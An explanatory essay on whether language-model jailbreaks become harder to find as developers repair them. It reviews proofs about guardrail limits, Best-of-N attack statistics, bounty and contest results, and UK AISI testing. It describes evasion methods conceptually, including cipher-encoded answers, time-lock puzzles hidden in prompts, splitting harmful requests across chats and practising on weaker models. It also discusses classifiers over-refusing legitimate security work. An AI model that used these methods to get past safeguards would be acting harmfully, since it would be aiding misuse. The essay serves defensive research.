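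Testers can be certain to find an attack eventually even if their chance of finding it falls each round, for example from 1/2 in the second round to 1/3 in the third, 1/4 in the fourth and so on. If the chances are instead the squares of these numbers, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that they never find it. Coverage can therefore fail if a company cuts back its testing too quickly, even if it never stops.

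When the list of possible attacks keeps growing, a weaker guarantee holds. Defenders still eventually gain permanent protection against each attack, provided that the chance of finding it in any round never falls below a fixed positive minimum, which can differ between attacks. But they may never be protected against all attacks at once. In Majumdar and Chavan's illustration, infinitely many attacks are open at the start and defenders permanently close one per round. Each attack is eventually closed (the tenth in round ten, for example), but infinitely many are open at any given time. The guarantee therefore does not stop an attacker who needs only one open attack.

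### How much one repair blocks

The number of attacks a repair blocks, its repair scope, can matter more than the amount of testing. Majumdar and Chavan consider testers who pick one attack at random in each round from a list of N. When k attacks are still open, the chance of picking one of them is k/N, so the next repair takes N/k rounds on average. Adding up these waits gives

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

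For 1,000 attacks, this is about 7,485 rounds. The first 500 repairs take 693 rounds, while the last ten take 2,929. If the attacks form ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, the same formula with N = 10 gives about 29 rounds. The table lists some variations.

| What each repair blocks | Expected rounds to close 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|
| One attack | 7,485 |
| A family of 10 | 519 |
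| A family of 100 | 29 |
| A family of 100, but half of all repairs fail | 59 |
| A family of 111, except for one attack that belongs to no family | About 1,000 |

The last row shows how much the example depends on attacks falling neatly into families. A single isolated attack takes 1,000 rounds to find on average, which is almost all of the total time.

Broad repairs also make lost repairs less damaging. If each round undoes 0.1% of earlier repairs, defenders who block one attack at a time will never get far below 500 open attacks, because at that point they lose repairs as fast as they make new ones. Defenders who block families of 100 attacks will have all ten families blocked about 90% of the time.

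Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of known attacks and harmless prompts, and requiring every update to block the attacks and allow the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts stop developers from passing the test by blocking everything. The test can verify that updates preserve the correct behavior on the stored prompts, but showing that a repair protects against a whole family of attacks requires a separate argument about why it covers them.

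### Guardrails with fixed rules

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, observes that researchers expect a defence to hold against every attack, while an attack needs to succeed only once. Several recent proofs address this standard, and each shows that a particular type of perfect protection is impossible.

Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev's theorem is that any fixed prompt checker will be unable to verify some truth about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that any fixed set of guardrails will let some jailbreaks through. In its announcement, NIST takes the proof to mean that conventional security methods can never make AI completely unassailable.

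The conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. The true statement that the checker can't verify has the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". If a checker could verify such a statement for a large n, a short program could search for a prompt that passes the check and output it, which would contradict the statement. But a guardrail doesn't need to verify such statements to decide whether a prompt is harmful. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" perfectly enforces a ban on that word, even though the theorem applies to it too.

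*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every possible string, a perfect filter on its outputs exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given string breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a policy against all programs that would do something harmful when run. Any filter for the latter policy makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

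Real models have a maximum output length, so a perfect filter always exists in principle, even if it is only a huge list of forbidden outputs. Nobody could write the list, but the proof no longer rules out a perfect filter. A system can also enforce some rules perfectly by monitoring what the model does. For example, software that can see and block every action an AI agent is about to take can enforce a ban on transferring money without predicting anything from the agent's text. This method doesn't help when the harm is in the content of a message.

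Vassilev accepts that the proof does not give attackers a method and that adding rules for newly found jailbreaks makes attacks harder. Majumdar and Chavan's theorems depend on such updates. Each attack can eventually be blocked even if every version of a defence misses something, as in their endless list.

### Censoring what a model writes

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, used the undecidability of program behaviour to argue that no filter can reliably detect harmful programs. They acknowledged that this result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, so they added another result for outputs of limited length.

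Suppose a user tells a model to write its answer in a reversible code, such as one that shifts every letter by three places. For any harmless text, some reversible code would turn a harmful answer into that text. A filter that sees only the output and doesn't know which codes the user can undo therefore can't rule out that a harmless-looking output is a harmful answer in disguise. To block everything that could be a disguised harmful answer, it would have to block every output. Otherwise, it would have to treat no output as harmful.

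The result assumes that the model can encode its answer in any code the user chooses. It doesn't cover filters that read the prompt, where the request for a code may be visible. Simple codes also tend to produce gibberish, which a filter can block, though it would then block some legitimate requests too. Hiding an answer in natural-sounding text is possible but harder for the model.

Glukhov and colleagues describe another problem that would remain even if a filter judged every output correctly. A user can ask for harmless parts of a harmful program in separate conversations and then combine them. No single prompt is a jailbreak, so the attack would not appear in a count of flawed inputs.

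### Prompts that bring out any behaviour a model retains

Safety training may make harmful behaviour very rare without removing it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component. The bad component starts with a small weight α. A prompt written in the bad component's style makes that component a better explanation of the text so far, so the model's continuation becomes more like what the bad component would produce.

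They prove that a prompt of the following length can bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad component's:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences

β measures how strongly each sentence distinguishes the two components. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 for models in Meta's Llama family, and log(1/α) at 18 to 30. If β is 5 and ε is 0.01, a prompt of about five sentences can bring out a bad component with a weight of one in 100 million. If the component is 100,000 times rarer, the prompt needs only about seven. Other safeguards also lengthen the prompt without preventing the attack. For example, generating 100 answers and releasing the best-behaved one adds about one sentence.

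This is a strong result within its assumptions, but real models may not divide neatly into two components that are distinguishable in each sentence. The theorem also requires α to be above zero, so it doesn't apply to behaviour that training has removed completely. Nor does it cover a separate filter that blocks the prompt.

Unlike many existence proofs, this one gives a method, which is to take sentences from the badly behaved component. Wolf and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, a 2023 model, with copies they had trained to misbehave standing in for that component. A few sentences from these copies were enough to change the original model's behaviour. An attacker without such a copy would need another way to find the right sentences.

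### Filters on what a model reads

A filter that uses much less computation than the model it protects may be unable to detect harmful requests that the model can read. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* using time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that anyone without the key needs a set amount of computation to read it. The attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides it in the apparently random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model recovers the hidden text, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. The filter can't do enough computation to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

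The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on a model designed to look for such puzzles. Ball and colleagues admit that the model is contrived, but reply that contrived attacks in cryptography have often come before real ones. They also prove a similar result for output filters, again with a specially constructed model and definition of harm. Their general conclusion, that external filters can't make AI safe, goes further than either proof. The proofs show that some models defeat every fast filter, but a given commercial model may not be one of them.

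Some defences rewrite prompts instead of refusing them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, show that such a defence can't do all three of these things: rewrite similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every prompt safe. As a safe prompt gradually changes into an unsafe one, the defence leaves it unchanged until it reaches the boundary of safety. Because the defence rewrites similar prompts similarly, it must also leave the prompt at the boundary unchanged, and that prompt isn't strictly safe.

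A prompt exactly at the boundary may be harmless, especially if the designers set the threshold cautiously. To show that clearly unsafe prompts get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply enough beyond the boundary. They have checked the theory by computer, and they say it does not cover safety training, hard blocklists, output filters, or any system that can reject a prompt.

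Prompt injection poses a different problem because the model has to read the material that contains the attack. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that if a model uses the same internal representation for instructions and data, no mechanism that works only within that representation can guarantee their separation. The paper still recommends layering imperfect defences and limiting what a hijacked model can do.

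Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave some cases unresolved. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An assistant that ignores the claim will reject genuine approvals, while one that believes it will accept forged ones. They argue informally that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without blocking some legitimate requests. The argument assumes that the assistant cannot verify the approval, for example by asking the department head.

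### Why existence says little about cost

A proof that a model has a jailbreak doesn't show how much it would cost to find one. Suppose one prompt in a thousand gets past one model's safeguards, and one in 10³⁰ gets past another's. Both models have an astronomical number of jailbreaks, so the proof holds for both. But if a dollar buys 1,000 attempts, an attacker guessing at random would spend about $1 to find a jailbreak for the first model and $10²⁷ for the second.

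The effort needed to find a working jailbreak depends on whether attackers can tell when they are getting closer, and whether they can reuse what worked on another model. Ball and colleagues' construction is an exception, because it is designed to let the attacker generate working prompts easily. The share of prompts that work doesn't determine the effort, because real attackers don't guess at random. Prompt length doesn't determine it either, because a five-sentence jailbreak is quick to type but may be one of 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of the same length.

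An attack can be possible in principle but take too much computation to carry out. For example, an attacker with unlimited computing power can break any system that encrypts long messages with a short key, but real attackers have limited computing power. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) explores whether designers of machine-learning systems could get similar protection, so that inputs that fool a system exist but are infeasible to find. The proofs about language models don't show that today's safeguards have this property.

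A filter can also make infinitely many errors and still have a very low error rate. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired, though there may be no general way to construct it. If a filter does let some forbidden outputs through, attackers who seek them out can cause large losses even when the average error rate is low. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $50 per use, even if the filter makes no mistakes with other users. Calculating this loss for a real system requires measured attack rates, which none of the proofs provide.

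Models of the discovery race between attacker and defender assume that a flaw certainly exists, but even then, searching for it may not be worth the attacker's money.

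## Test results on which assumptions hold for language models

Researchers and AI companies have used automated attacks, contests and bounties to measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak and whether blocking one makes the next harder to find. A proof that jailbreaks exist doesn't answer either question. Many of the results come from companies testing their own products, which may make the defences look stronger than they are. Academic work may have the opposite bias. In 16 reviews of AI security, Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, and argues that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions.

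### How success grows with attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent 159 harmful requests to leading models of the time, with small random changes each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 altered attempts, and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 and worked for half of the requests.

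Hughes and colleagues fitted the results with a power law, in which N is the number of attempts per request:

−log(share of requests that succeed) = aN⁻ᵇ

The two Claude figures give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. The table compares this curve with what would happen if every request were equally hard.

| Attempts per request | Requests that succeed, on the fitted curve | If all requests were equally hard |
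|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 78% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 88% | nearly 100% |

Harmful requests therefore vary greatly in difficulty, as software flaws do. If a developer had permanently blocked each request the first time it succeeded, new successes on the fitted curve would have been about 14 times rarer per attempt between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts than between 100 and 1,000. That corresponds to an exponent g of about 1.1, close to the 1/t law. Language models may well have the spread of difficulty that Anderson's theorem needs, but it is doubtful that developers can block requests permanently.

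The power law itself is also in doubt, since *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow one cleanly. Other researchers had reported that success starts to grow exponentially after enough attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited number of requests in the tests. Once only a few hard requests are left, the easiest of them dominates the curve, and the chance that every attempt at a single request has failed falls exponentially as attempts increase. Hughes and colleagues predicted the results of 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but that is only a tenfold extrapolation.

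Repeated attempts also count only if they differ. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending a blocked prompt 10,000 times counts as one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report how many distinct responses their attempts produced.

A jailbreak found this way is less dependable than most software exploits. When Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that had worked, only about 20% of the replies were harmful. An attacker can retry until one works, which takes an average of five attempts, but each retry gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

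### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to millions of people. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate what such a test will miss. It has four steps:

1. For each test query, measure p, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer. For one particular answer, testers can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if p is far too small to show up in ordinary testing.
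2. Convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Extreme-value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the size of rare floods, predicts roughly a straight line for many kinds of data.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

A straight line here means that the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Hughes and colleagues used the same kind of curve, but for the share of requests that succeed instead of the riskiest query.

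Suppose a company tests 5,000 queries. The riskiest has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth-riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance. The tenth-riskiest of 5,000 queries is about as risky as the riskiest of 500, so a tenfold increase in queries raises p, the riskiest query's chance of producing a harmful answer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase.

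| Number of queries | Exponent of p | Chance that the riskiest query gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 5,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 500,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 5 million | −1.19 | 6.5% |

If five million users each send one query, the riskiest query has a 6.5% chance of getting a harmful answer. Many others carry smaller risks, and the chance of at least one harmful answer across all five million is about 72%. But sending each of the 5,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced none.

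When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They tested increases of up to a thousandfold, which matches the increase in this example. But the result depends heavily on a few queries. If the riskiest test query had been about a third as risky, this two-point version of the forecast would have given 1.3% instead of 6.5%.

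The method also assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as during the test. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails. The forecast therefore estimates accidents and casual misuse better than it estimates what a determined attacker could do.

### A public contest on AI agents

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and participants got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had targeted. Prompt injections succeeded in 27% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in the chat.

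The prizes come to less than $3 per success, while the median reward for a software flaw in Sridhar and Ng's data was about $370. But many of the 62,000 successes came from the same few strategies, so counting each success as a separate flaw would be like counting every machine that one exploit breaks into.

The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. One query broke 20–60% of the targeted rules, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them on most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest. The organisers chose attacks that had already succeeded, so an attacker starting from nothing would do worse.

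Attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company shared weaknesses. In software, by contrast, an exploit for one browser usually fails on a competitor's. When attacks transfer between models, an attacker can practise on a cheap or poorly monitored model and then attack another, whose developer sees only the last few attempts.

More layers of defence did stop many people in a smaller contest. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes ten days of challenges with 217 active participants. About 98% solved the introductory task. The last task had several defences, and only 34% solved it, though that was still more than 70 people.

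### Bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed records of people searching for universal jailbreaks. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that check user inputs and the main model's outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month bounty on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten dangerous questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, and Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One seemed to, but it relied on an ordinary programming error that let answers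 continue briefly after a classifier had flagged them.

The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a usable product. In February 2025 the company opened a more practical version to the public. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants passed at least one of its eight questions. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal.

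The difference between the two results could be due to chance. If people found universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would be a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The bounty therefore doesn't establish that the prototype was stronger, although the prototype's refusal rate suggests that it was.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later tests. It classes a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last column shows how many jailbreaks got answers to all eight.

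| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts per high-risk jailbreak | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two such classifiers, the cheaper one first | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The production system looks almost four times as strong as the older classifiers, but the counts are small. If it were no stronger, it would still have had about a 12% chance of yielding at most one high-risk jailbreak. The three newer systems combined provide better evidence, with 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. If nothing had improved, a gap that large in their favour would appear only about one time in 20. The questions and rewards also changed between tests, so the comparison is rough.

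A universal jailbreak may still exist for a system with a zero in the last column. Expert testers outside the bounty found some for the two-classifier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the production system without finding one, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about one per 600 hours.

Reports of how long a jailbreak took to find can also mislead. The four universal jailbreaks of the older classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one in the next row took 100. These figures exclude the time spent by everyone who failed. If 100 people each search for 37 hours and one of them succeeds after 30, the finder's time is 30 hours, but the group has searched for 3,700 hours in total.

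### Expert effort in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, it reported a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, which the UK government described as a rise from minutes to several hours. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

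Gains in jailbreak resistance are uneven across harms and companies. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, which companies had invested in preventing, but only ten minutes for some other harms. Across companies' latest models, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

The most recent jailbreaks did not take much longer to develop. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. According to a blog post by the security company Penligent, which quotes OpenAI's documentation, AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours.

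At $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200, which is very cheap for an attack that works on a whole category of requests. By comparison, a broker reportedly offered $5 million or more for a way into an iPhone. The comparison is imperfect because AISI's testers are unusually skilled, and a jailbreak gives access to a model's help rather than to someone's phone.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by almost four-fifths. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average instead of 2.4, so even a large improvement in the refusal rate can do little to stop someone who keeps trying.

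Expert hours may soon be a poor measure of how hard an attack is. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The difficulty of an attack would then depend mainly on computing power and on how many attempts the attacker can make before somebody notices.

Anthropic did not update its classifiers or block persistent users during the public challenge, though it could do both in normal use. If a company closed an account after ten blocked requests, an attack that needed 50,000 attempts, nearly all of them blocked, would use up about 5,000 accounts. Monitoring could therefore make jailbreaks harder to develop, even if it eliminated none of them, unless attackers could develop them on another model first.

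### Whether a repair blocks related attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested repair scope by training improved classifiers on some jailbreak techniques and then trying 5,681 attempts that used others. The model blocked more than 95% of these attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Training on a wider variety of attacks generally improved the results.

So blocking known attacks can also block many new ones. But the researchers generated the test attempts in advance, whereas an attacker who sees an attempt fail can adjust the next one. Participants in the public challenge could do this, and one of them found a universal jailbreak within a week.

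OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 may have been narrower. Penligent writes that OpenAI fixed the specific attacks AISI had reported, while AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Repairs can also be hard to confirm. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) measures how much an attacker loses when the most effective known jailbreaks stop working. The researchers ranked a collection of jailbreaks by their success on 15 models, then removed the top 60, leaving the ten weakest. An algorithm that learned from its results which of the ten to use still succeeded about half the time, compared with about 20% for one that chose without learning. The experiment removed jailbreaks from the collection but did not repair the models. A real repair that stopped the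 top 60 would probably also have stopped some of the other ten, so the test shows that attackers have many alternatives but not how many would still work after a repair.

An attack that gets past a repair may still be worth less to the attacker, because evading the defense can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two methods of evading the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. Software exploits rarely have this drawback, since stolen files are just as useful no matter how the thief got in. But the loss varied a lot between the two methods, so attackers can look for ones that reduce performance less.

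### What broad repairs cost

A filter can block more attacks by refusing everything that looks slightly suspicious, but it then refuses more harmless users too. The prototype had a 44% refusal rate. The improved classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the model's refusal rate. The production system of 2026 refused 0.05% of traffic and was apparently at least as hard to jailbreak. Better classifiers have therefore made broad repairs less disruptive to harmless users, at least for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about.

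Hacking is a harder case because defenders and attackers ask models for many of the same things. In its 2026 model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that it would prefer to allow, and this margin is larger than in earlier models. The model may therefore refuse to help programmers look for flaws in their own code. This slows defenders down, so the safeguard can also reduce the number of flaws that get fixed.

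### Whether repairs last

Retention has the least evidence. Earlier studies found that further training can weaken a model's safety training, and an October 2026 result from AISI suggests that leaving dangerous material out of the training data may have the same weakness. AISI studied protein-design models whose developers had used this safeguard, and found that it worked well at first but would not necessarily survive further training. The evidence for chatbots is indirect because these models handle proteins instead of ordinary text and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and retrain them.

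A separate classifier is easier to preserve because retraining the main model does not change it. Anthropic's production system gives up part of this advantage to save money. Its first stage uses the main model's internal activity, which makes it very cheap to run, but each new model needs its own version.

New models don't reliably get rid of old attacks either, since old attacks still worked on the two models that had not been in the agent contest. The contest's organisers also found no consistent link between a model's capability and its robustness. A better test of whether fixes last would rerun every fixed jailbreak on each of the company's later models. Companies may do this privately, but without published results outsiders can't estimate how often a fix is lost.

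### Depletion or rising cost

The data show that attacks take increasing effort in a few well-protected categories, but they don't show depletion, which would mean that testers searching the same system with the same effort found fewer jailbreaks as its developers fixed them. A company can make attacks harder by putting a better filter in front of a model, even if the model has as many weaknesses as before. None of these programs measured depletion. Cunningham and colleagues compared different systems, and Anthropic didn't change its classifiers during the public challenge, where successes came late because people were learning.

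Each new model also changes the system before anyone can observe a long decline in flaw reports. In OpenBSD, it took about six years for reports of foundational flaws to show a statistically significant decline, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra all came out in 2026.

Some basic figures published for software vulnerabilities have not been published for jailbreaks, such as the rate of rediscovery and how long one typically stays usable. Jailbreaks also have no equivalent of the CVE catalogue, and people disagree about what would belong in one. For example, Kovacs reports that in June 2026 Anthropic rejected a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 because some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only public information.

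Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. The score depends on what other tools can already do. A jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw before its discovery in 2021 would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw. Anyone keeping a catalogue of jailbreaks would therefore need to rescore them regularly.

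Records of attackers' effort are better for language models than for software, because an AI company can log every attempt and estimate the hours spent, whereas bug bounty programs seldom know how long people searched without success. If companies published these logs for a model that stayed in service for a year, with the date of every repair, researchers could calculate the exponent g directly.
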